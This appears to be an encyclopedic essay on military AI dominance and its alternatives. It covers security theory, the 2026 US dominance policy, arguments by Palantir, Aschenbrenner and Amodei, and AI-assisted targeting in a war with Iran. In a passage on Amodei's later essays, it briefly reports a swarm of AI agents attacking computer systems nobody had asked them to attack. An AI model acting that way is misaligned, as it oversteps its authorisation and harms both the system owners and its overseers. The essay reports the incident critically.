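# Military Dominance and Alternative Ways to Secure Free Societies in the Age of AI

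## What security, military dominance and a free society mean

Scholars of war and peace have long debated whether a free society is safest when it is the strongest, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through the armed forces has revived the question. In this debate, a free society is one with civil liberties, the rule of law and a government that voters can remove. Many officials, companies and writers hold that such societies can stay safe only if they lead in military AI, and the US government has declared AI dominance an aim. Critics answer that seeking dominance may fail, provoke rivals and damage freedom at home. They propose instead deterrence without superiority, agreements with rivals, defence by the whole society, and technology that favours defenders.

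People on both sides often use the same words for different things. "Security" can mean safety from invasion or freedom from fear, and "dominance" sometimes means only having the better army. An imaginary country helps to keep these meanings apart. It is a democracy of five million people that shares a long land border with a much larger, heavily armed neighbour, and it will never be the strongest country in its region. If safety depends on being the strongest, this country can only rely on a stronger ally or hope that it isn't attacked.

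### Whose security, against what, and by what means

Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that the phrase "national security" let people put an attractive label on whatever policy they already favoured. He defined security objectively as the absence of threats to "acquired values", the things a nation already has, such as its independence, and subjectively as the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. A nation's fear may not match the threat it faces. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees against Germany, and other members of the League of Nations suspected it of hysteria. Wolfers thought the French had shown more foresight than the British, who offered only short-term guarantees.

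David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, reworded the objective half as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". This small change is useful because, under the new wording, security can improve even when the threat remains. Building codes don't prevent earthquakes, but they make people more secure because fewer houses fall down. Similarly, the small democracy can limit the damage its neighbour could do by keeping copies of its land registry abroad and spare transformers in a warehouse.

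Baldwin also asked anyone who invokes security to specify whose security they mean and which values it covers. To compare policies, they should also say how much security they want, against which threats, by what means, over what period and what they would give up for it. For the small democracy, the security in question might be that of the state or of the people living in it. The threat might be an invasion, an attack on the power grid or the country's own secret police, and the means might be missiles, an alliance, a treaty or neutrality.

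Wolfers noticed that people who called for a policy of national security usually assumed it would rely on military means. Yet in 1919 France and President Woodrow Wilson both wanted security against Germany and favoured opposite policies. France wanted lasting military superiority over a powerless Germany, while Wilson thought fair treatment would be safer because it would give Germany less reason to attack again. Wolfers added that a weak country's best option may be to convince its stronger neighbours that they can trust its neutrality.

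The best way to achieve security also depends on the time period considered. Baldwin wrote that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a householder from the neighbours in the short run, but befriending them may be better in the long run.

Baldwin argued that a country should weigh the value of additional security against what it gives up to get it. He was answering the common argument that security comes before everything else because people cannot enjoy prosperity or freedom without it. The same is true of breathable air and drinkable water, he replied, yet nobody concludes that a country should spend its whole budget on water. His reply applies directly to dominance, which aims for a very large amount of security.

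### Persons, states and the things a free society protects

The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* introduced "human security", which puts people before states and ties safety to development rather than arms. The report divided it into seven kinds, including food, health and political security. GDRC's *Human Security* summarises political security as protection from state repression. It includes freedom of the press, of speech and of voting, and an end to political imprisonment and disappearances. If the small democracy's army holds the border while its police lock up journalists, the journalists lack political security even though the state is secure.

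Roland Paris (2001) objected in *Human Security* that the term "human security" was "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and gave little help to policymakers who must rank competing goals. He suggested keeping it as the name of a broad field of research. Some governments had similar doubts. In a 2010 UN General Assembly debate, several speakers found the notion too imprecise, though others called it forward-thinking (*General Assembly Concludes Human Security Debate*, 2010). In *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), the General Assembly agreed on a common understanding that human security neither replaces state security nor entails the threat or use of force.

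Paris seems right about budgets. If hunger, disease, crime and invasion are all security threats, a finance minister cannot use the word "security" to decide which to spend money on first. The objection is much weaker against the narrower idea of political security, which provides a fairly definite test of any defence policy, namely whether it leaves citizens freer from repression, including by their own government.

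A free society needs that test because, besides territory, it has to protect its liberties, elections that can remove a government, and open debate in which people can find out that the government is wrong, including about defence. Wolfers observed that Americans already justified armaments as a way to protect individual liberty. By that reasoning, national security is a means of protecting liberty and can be judged by whether it does so. He also reported the complaint, from Europe and Asia, that making a nation safe would help little if its people lost their liberties and social welfare in the process.

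In *AI at the nexus of security and freedom*, the political scientist and former soldier Daniel Trusilo (2026) argues that freedom requires real alternatives, reliable information and time to think, as well as the absence of coercion. An enemy can therefore attack a society's freedom without taking land or forcing anyone to do anything. The larger neighbour could do this by flooding the small democracy with forged recordings of candidates in the week before an election. A government can do comparable harm to its own society. A state that gives up democracy and freedom to defend itself has, in Trusilo's words, "hollowed out the very reason for the defense". Political scientists use the term "garrison state" for a society that permanent preparation for war has remade in this way.

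### How much force is enough

*Military superiority* means having stronger forces than any likely opponent. *Military dominance* means superiority so large that opponents cannot effectively resist. The term also refers to the policy of seeking such superiority. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term common in writing about very advanced AI, is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. *Sufficiency* means having enough force to protect oneself, however much others have.

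If the larger neighbour has a thousand tanks and the small democracy has a hundred, the neighbour has superiority. It has dominance only if it could also blind the small country's radars, cut its communications and occupy it without serious resistance. Even then it would lack a decisive strategic advantage, since distant powers could still defy it. The small democracy might have sufficiency despite being weaker by every measure, if its hundred tanks, minefields and reservists mean the neighbour would lose more than it gained by invading.

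Some people deny that sufficiency is possible because they think of security as all or nothing. Baldwin quotes an American general, Jacob Devers, who held that "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." On that view, only dominance could be enough, and perhaps not even that. Wolfers thought absolute security was unattainable, because it would require world domination, and then the insecurities would move inside the empire and probably grow. He also thought each increment of security requires a larger sacrifice of other values, until the gain no longer justifies the sacrifice. In practice, he thought, nations tend to make the least effort that gives them what they consider adequate protection.

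Strength is still useful. Wolfers placed possible opponents on a spectrum, from states that will attack whenever they can succeed to states that would not attack however easy it was. Only strength helps against the first kind, while arming against the second can only frighten them. Most cases that worry governments lie in between but much closer to the dangerous end, so he recommended building up the power to resist while also removing the opponent's reasons to attack. Nobody can be certain where a given neighbour stands, and much of the disagreement about dominance comes from different guesses about that.

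### Deterrence and the security dilemma

A country can prevent an attack without being able to win a war. *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening unacceptable harm in return, and *deterrence by denial* means making an attack unlikely to succeed. The small democracy relies on punishment if it points missiles at its neighbour's oil refineries, and on denial if it mines the border and trains reservists to hold the roads. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, distinguishes the two by what they damage. Denial disrupts the aggressor's forces ("guns") and so raises the chance of stopping the attack, while punishment makes attacking more damaging to the aggressor by harming what its civilians value ("butter"). If deterrence fails, the mines still slow the invaders down, but burning the refineries may not.

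The *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), John Herz described how groups with no higher authority to protect them gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others insecure and drives them to prepare for the worst. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis compared this with domestic life, where bars on a window alarm only burglars. Warships built for defense can also threaten states that plan no attack. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat.

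The dilemma is worst for exposed countries. After the Napoleonic Wars, Jervis wrote, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly, because it was an island and would have time to act once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs. The small democracy is as exposed as Austria was but lacks an army like Austria's. Jervis saw a benefit in making countries harder to hurt, since states that can survive being cheated or surprised find it easier to trust others. But he made an exception for a state that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than most others. Because it is safe, it can exploit them, so they grow apprehensive and arm. This early warning about dominance applies even to a dominant state with good intentions.

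The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Geography and technology both affect it. Where defence is easier, a state can protect itself without being able to threaten its neighbours, so they have less reason to match its arms purchases. The dilemma is also less severe when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Jervis combined these two conditions into four possible situations. A minefield on the small democracy's side of the border is plainly defensive, but a long-range drone could be used to stop an invasion or to begin one, so the neighbour's generals have to plan for either.

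### Military AI and what it runs on

Trusilo describes AI as present in every part of military operations, much as it is in civilian life, and not only in robots that shoot. In target selection, software combines data from many sensors and suggests what to strike. Trusilo cites reports of two tools used in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, that flag buildings and people as possible targets and give a human operator a recommendation with a confidence estimate. The law of war requires a person to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military aim, and Trusilo points out that a confidence figure such as ninety per cent doesn't show which factors produced it.

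Once switched on, an *autonomous weapon* picks out and attacks targets without a person approving each one. *Cyber operations* break into an opponent's computers or keep intruders out of one's own. Trusilo gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-sponsored group that gained hidden access to water and power systems in the United States. He notes that AI tools that can find a way into such systems can also flag intruders. AI also helps with *planning*, such as by comparing supply routes or estimating how a battle might go. Trusilo does not want democracies to give up these uses of AI because he thinks it dangerous to forgo tools that an opponent will use, but this leaves open how large a lead, if any, a democracy needs.

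Many of these uses can draw on general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large amounts of data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can run by downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Compute* is the chips and computing capacity needed to train and run models.

The small democracy probably cannot afford the compute to train a frontier model. It could rent access from a foreign company, but the company or its government could cut off that access in a crisis. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off, but its neighbour could do the same. Either way it needs chips, and another state can count them, embargo them or bomb the buildings that house them.

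## The case for military superiority in AI

In January 2026 the US government adopted military dominance in AI as official policy. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its strategy in a six-page memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed it on 9 January. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that the department issued two related memoranda the same day and that Hegseth gave a speech three days later.

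Hegseth wrote that AI will change the character of war within a decade, that the US military already leads its adversaries in adopting it, and that the contest will remain a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins". He listed computing power, AI models, capital markets and two decades of combat data among the American advantages. Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to exploit them. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to find new ways of fighting with AI. Open Arsenal is intended to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a third project gives commercial AI models to three million soldiers and civilian staff.

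Suppliers must deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and within 180 days every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth also told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend. He offered no evidence for that ranking, and he did not say how large a lead amounts to dominance or what the United States would do with such a lead. He was giving orders to his staff, and the reasons for the policy have to be found in the arguments of the companies and writers who support it.

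### Palantir and hard power

*The Technological Republic* (2025) calls for a new union of the state and the software industry, so that the United States and its allies "remain as dominant in this century as they were in the last". Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, who wrote the book, are the chief executive and head of corporate affairs of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. They think Silicon Valley has forgotten its military origins. For a time after the Second World War, they write, factories in Santa Clara County made all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles, but the region's best engineers now make shopping and photo-sharing apps, and many refuse military work. Karp and Zamiska expect drone swarms and robots to dominate the battlefield, and they want the Pentagon to learn to design and buy them.

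Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X on 18 April 2026, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto*. Within days the post had 32 million views, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. Many of the points concern culture, religion or public life, but four of those in Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* make up a compact case for military strength:

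- Free societies need more than moral appeal to prevail. They need hard power, and in this century software will supply it.
- Adversaries will build AI weapons without stopping for "theatrical debates", so the open question is who builds them and for what purpose.
- The atomic age of deterrence is ending, and an age of deterrence built on AI is about to begin.
- American power has made possible nearly a century without a war between great powers.

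The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, disliked most of the document but mostly agreed with the last of these points. He flatly rejected the claim about the atomic age, because an AI arms race doesn't end the nuclear one. He also thought "everyone's doing it" was a poor reason to build AI weapons. He thought a better reason was that AI might greatly strengthen the armed forces, though he added that the technology still has many kinks.

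### From Aschenbrenner to the entente strategy

Another argument is based on the expectation that AI will soon surpass people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely read version of it in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, around the end of the decade. He argued that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He wanted the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence, much as it had with the atomic bomb. Under his plan, once American victory was clear, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and no interference in its internal affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

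Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar four months later in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it the *entente strategy*, a term from work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and denying chips and chip-making tools to adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the "stick") while offering access to AI's benefits to any country that supported the coalition (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until even the worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest than facing a stronger enemy alone. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the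 Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei has kept the core of this plan, though he has changed other parts of it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier. Amodei argued that the releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted back to him in an interview. Some people instead took the releases as proof that restrictions on chip exports had failed.

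A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei was more worried about what states could do with AI. He described drone swarms that could beat any army and also follow every citizen, and surveillance that could produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government. He concluded that at some level democracies can answer threats from autocracies only if they "match and outclass them militarily". But he feared that democratic governments might turn the same tools on their own people, so he argued that they should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He would allow fully autonomous weapons, but only with great caution, because a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's obedience.

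In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out more specific duties for the coalition. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. They would keep their sovereignty but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. He suggested, for example, banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for such weapons. He wrote that ideally the whole world would eventually join.

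Amodei's two latest essays call for the leaders in AI to slow down. Over the summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in one incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common speed limits among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. Amodei intended the plan to preserve the American lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the United States should talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls.

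The change from his January position is smaller than it looks. He had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable, but he had also suggested that a lead over autocracies would give democracies a few years to "spend" on building more carefully. Some supporters of superiority reject using a lead this way. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objected that any slowdown by the leader helps the country behind it.

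### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the most detailed attempt to show that democracies can get and keep a lead. It contrasts two futures. In one, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, but China puts them to use faster, which shifts the balance of power in its favor.

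The American advantage in AI comes mostly from chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison leaves out the chips made by Google and Amazon. By another estimate, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Yet Anthropic puts the current American lead in models at only "several months" or more.

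Anthropic attributes the mismatch to two loopholes. Chinese companies still get American chips by smuggling them or renting them in data centres abroad. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also practise *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers, and Anthropic accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Anthropic wants the US government to close both loopholes and promote exports of American AI.

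The forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead therefore depends on whether smuggled chips and copied answers are what keep Chinese companies close. If they are, better enforcement should widen the gap, but it will do less if the reason is mostly the talent of the companies' engineers, which Anthropic itself calls world-class.

### What the lead is for

These authors all want free societies to be ahead, but they have at least three different uses for a lead.

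The most modest argument for military superiority in AI is deterrence. A country that is clearly stronger in AI, or at least strong enough to make aggression fail, gives others a reason not to attack. Palantir predicted an age of deterrence built on AI, and in Anthropic's optimistic scenario, America's overwhelming advantage is a "powerful deterrent to aggression". Some critics of the race accept a version of this argument that doesn't require an overwhelming advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that democracies need enough technological and military capability to deter attack, but called Amodei's case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated".

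Amodei, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner also want a lead that a coalition can bargain with. Anthropic expects it to give the United States leverage over China on AI safety, strategic competition and trade. On this view, superiority is partly a means to an agreement and has to last only until the other side accepts the terms.

The most ambitious use of military superiority is lasting hegemony, in which free societies stay so far ahead that nobody can challenge them. Few people openly argue for it under that name. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that some people in American security and technology circles privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", while Amodei and RAND call it an entente. Karp and Zamiska come close to arguing for hegemony when they ask for another century of dominance, and so does Hegseth, who wants to maintain dominance and doesn't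 say when the race would end.

Amodei's own position also comes close to hegemony. An "eternal 1991" is permanent by definition, and *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, in Arena Magazine, took his 2024 essay as a vision that might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. In his favour, he would let any country join the coalition if it meets the coalition's standards. Beijing may see little difference between this and hegemony, since the Communist Party would have to give up much of its system of control to qualify.

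Palantir and Amodei agree that rivals won't stop, that American companies should arm democracies, and that nuclear weapons may not deter as they once did. They disagree about who should restrain the government. Palantir's summary lists no forbidden uses. It argues that engineers should build better software for the military, just as they should build a better rifle if a Marine asks for one, while the country continues to debate whether to fight. Amodei wants legal limits and an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He also thinks debate about autonomous weapons is necessary, whereas Palantir calls debate about military technology theatrical.

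The disagreement had practical consequences in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Gioino (2026) reported that the dispute also threatened Palantir, which could lose technology its core product needs.

### What the authors sell

Most of these authors would profit if governments took their advice. Palantir took over Project Maven, a military AI programme, after employee protests led Google not to renew its contract in 2018. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Palantir also received a $30 million contract, without competitive bidding, to build software that tracks deportations. Gülen reports that Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, described the 22 points as the public ideology of a company that depends on such contracts. Moynihan, a critic quoted by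 Common Dreams, said Palantir earns more in an AI arms race than under AI regulation.

Anthropic has a stake as well. The Decoder reported that critics of Amodei point to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. The policies in the 2028 paper would also keep chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors, stop them from copying its models and help Anthropic sell abroad. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.

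None of this makes the arguments wrong, and some evidence points the other way. Anthropic lost government business over its limits on military use. It also stopped selling to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms headquartered in China, as its executive Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee. Still, readers have reason to be more careful with claims that only the seller can check, such as how much a company's newest model adds to military power.

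### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together, their writings rest on five premises:

1. Rivals will build military AI whatever free societies do.
2. A lead in AI gives decisive military power.
3. Free societies can keep the lead long enough for it to matter.
4. A free society will use the lead with restraint.
5. No other policy protects free societies as well.

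How strong each premise must be depends on the purpose of the lead. If the purpose is deterrence, AI need not be decisive on its own, as long as falling behind would invite attack. Bargaining requires an advantage that is large enough to change the other side's calculations and lasts as long as the talks. Hegemony requires all five premises in their strongest form, including a permanent lead.

**Rivals will build it anyway.** Anthropic cites China's conduct as evidence. Chinese military strategists regard AI as the way to catch up with and then overtake the US armed forces, and the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Beijing also began its big state chip programmes before the United States imposed export controls. Amodei argues more generally that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the rewards are enormous, and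 nobody can enforce a ban. There is good evidence that China will build military AI, but weaker evidence about how much and how fast, which may depend partly on what the United States does.

**A lead would be decisive.** Amodei asks readers to imagine a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. Ten million each could work on strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons design and intelligence. He writes that a country three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

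Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War has the advantage of using a real event. By his figures, the coalition had about 300 dead and Iraq at least 20,000, a gap he attributed to better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, none of which was extraordinary. But the coalition also had more aircraft, months to prepare and an opponent with few allies, so the war can't show how much technology would have achieved without those advantages.

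The best recent evidence comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. This measured result shows how suddenly an advantage can appear. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But the Firefox result concerns browser repair, and it is much less certain that a lead in models would carry over to winning wars. JPMorganChase analysts describe China as betting that adopting AI widely and building it into physical systems will matter more than having the best model.

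**The lead can last.** Besides the chip figures, Anthropic cites Chinese executives who complain that they cannot get enough chips. Chhabra told the senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Amodei also argues that each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may pull away and become very hard to catch. This hasn't yet produced the gap between American and Chinese models that Anthropic hopes for.

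In the closest historical case, the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for only four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. That was less time than many American officials had expected. A supporter of the entente strategy can reply that four years might be enough if the coalition has an offer ready.

**Free societies will show restraint.** The American nuclear monopoly supports this part of the case. While it lasted, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or use threats to force it out of Eastern Europe, even when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. In 1946 it had proposed putting atomic energy under international control, though on terms that Moscow refused. A dictatorship with the same monopoly might well have behaved worse. But the United States also held back because its early stockpile was small and the Soviet army would have advanced to the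 Rhine in a war.

Palantir makes a broader argument for American dominance, citing the long peace since 1945. No two great powers have fought a world war in that time, and the United States was the strongest country for most of it. But for much of the Cold War the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States in return, so the long peace supports mutual deterrence at least as well as it supports American dominance. It is also weak evidence of how a government that no rival could resist would behave.

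Proponents of military superiority differ in how much they trust free societies to restrain themselves. Karp and Zamiska associate the West with the protection of individual rights against the state, and Palantir's summary suggests universal national service, so that the country fights only if everyone shares the risk. Hegseth accepts existing law as the limit. Amodei doesn't trust custom or current law to provide enough restraint, and points out that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places and have AI sort through them. He thinks democracies still have to secure limits through legislation or even a constitutional amendment. A writer in Current Affairs objected that Amodei was meanwhile helping to give the technology to a government that had just invaded another country.

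**Nothing else would protect free societies as well.** Palantir argues that free societies need hard power because moral appeals have failed. Amodei examines the alternatives in more detail. He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with powerful AI, because it might find and strike missile submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect a launch. Defensive technology might work, but he thinks only a country with comparably powerful AI could build it. If democracies stopped developing powerful AI, autocracies would continue. A balance of power might prevent conquest, but each autocracy could still use AI to permanently subjugate its own people.

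The last of these arguments goes beyond the security of free societies, which could be safe even if other countries remained dictatorships, however bad that would be for the people living in them. Preventing dictatorship elsewhere requires the power to change how other states govern themselves, which is a much larger ambition than defence. On nuclear weapons, Amodei grants that deterrence may still hold but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. That is a good reason to protect submarines and satellites, but it is a reason to seek superiority only if superiority is less risky than the alternatives. Judging that requires examining the alternatives at least as closely as he examines nuclear deterrence.

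The small democracy on its neighbour's border could never achieve military superiority in AI by itself. Under Amodei's proposal, it would join a coalition that gave it chips it could not make, AI it could not train and allies pledged to defend it. In exchange, it would accept limits on what its own police may do. It would also depend on the coalition's strongest member to keep the agreement.

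## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting military power

A lead in AI justifies great expense and risk only if it both lasts and wins or prevents wars. The best evidence so far about its value in war comes from Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth ordered his department to pursue dominance in military AI. Iran was far behind both countries in AI, so if such a lead is decisive, its effect should have been easy to see there.

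Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, predicting that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation that AI had really driven. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who went further, saying that a system that shortens the "kill chain" from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to checking whether the strike worked.

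### What Maven did

American officers use Palantir's Maven Smart System to find targets and order strikes. Before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington research institute CSIS, analysts consulted eight or nine separate systems, sometimes carrying printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

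Maven puts military data on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models scan drone video and satellite pictures and draw a box around anything that looks like a target, and a person checks each one. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Anthropic's model Claude, which Palantir built into the system, lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

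This saves a great deal of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in industry.

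AI also helped protect American aircrews. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said threat intelligence now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

### Three minutes a target

The defence analyst John Arquilla sees this speed as the source of the war's worst mistakes. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he puts the pace of the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, or one every 2.9 minutes. The Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

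These figures are the intervals between one target and the next. They equal the time for review only if a single team checks every target in turn. If twenty people each check a different target, the time per target is twenty times longer:

| Pace | Interval between targets | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| First day in Iran (1,000 targets) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Arquilla's estimate (500 a day) | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
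| White House count (13,000 in 38 days) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Air Force goal (1,000 an hour) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Central Command had also reviewed targets before the war began, so Arquilla's figure of three minutes is a warning about the pace, not a measurement of how long anyone looked at a given building. His worry about the Air Force's goal is harder to answer. Reviewing each target for an hour, at a rate of 1,000 targets an hour, would take 1,000 reviewers on duty at all times, or 3,000 across three shifts. That is more staff than the 2003 cell had, and it would erase Maven's labour savings.

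### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ slightly.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security, Iranians separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, fenced it, painted its walls in bright colours and added playgrounds. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note about it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, the note had no effect because the analyst had entered it in a tool with no link to the official target database.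 That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

Accounts differ on how much of the blame belongs to AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. US officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report based on American coverage, said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials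 ignored them for "expediency". In late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Whichever account is right, the US military had one of the best language models in the world and used it on top of a forty-year-old database. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career for two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A better model would not have fixed the database or the shortage of targeting staff. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it simply copies the way armed forces already work.

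### Whether the war achieved its aims

The war has not ended. A ceasefire began on 8 April and a memorandum of understanding followed in June, but Dunya News' *US-Iran war* records new American strikes on 8 July, and the two sides have kept attacking each other. The main dispute is now over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that carries Gulf oil to the ocean. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Tehran would not negotiate over its seven conditions for reopening the strait and that more tankers had been attacked. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships. It also said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf in recent months, so ships can still get through the strait, though it is dangerous.

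American commanders call the bombing a success. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces met their military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Some outside analysts largely agree. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimated that the war set back Iran's nuclear programme by three to five years and devastated its defence industries, though Iran's uranium remained. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Tehran is losing in the long run, but it also calls a final victory unattainable and advises the allies to consolidate their gains.

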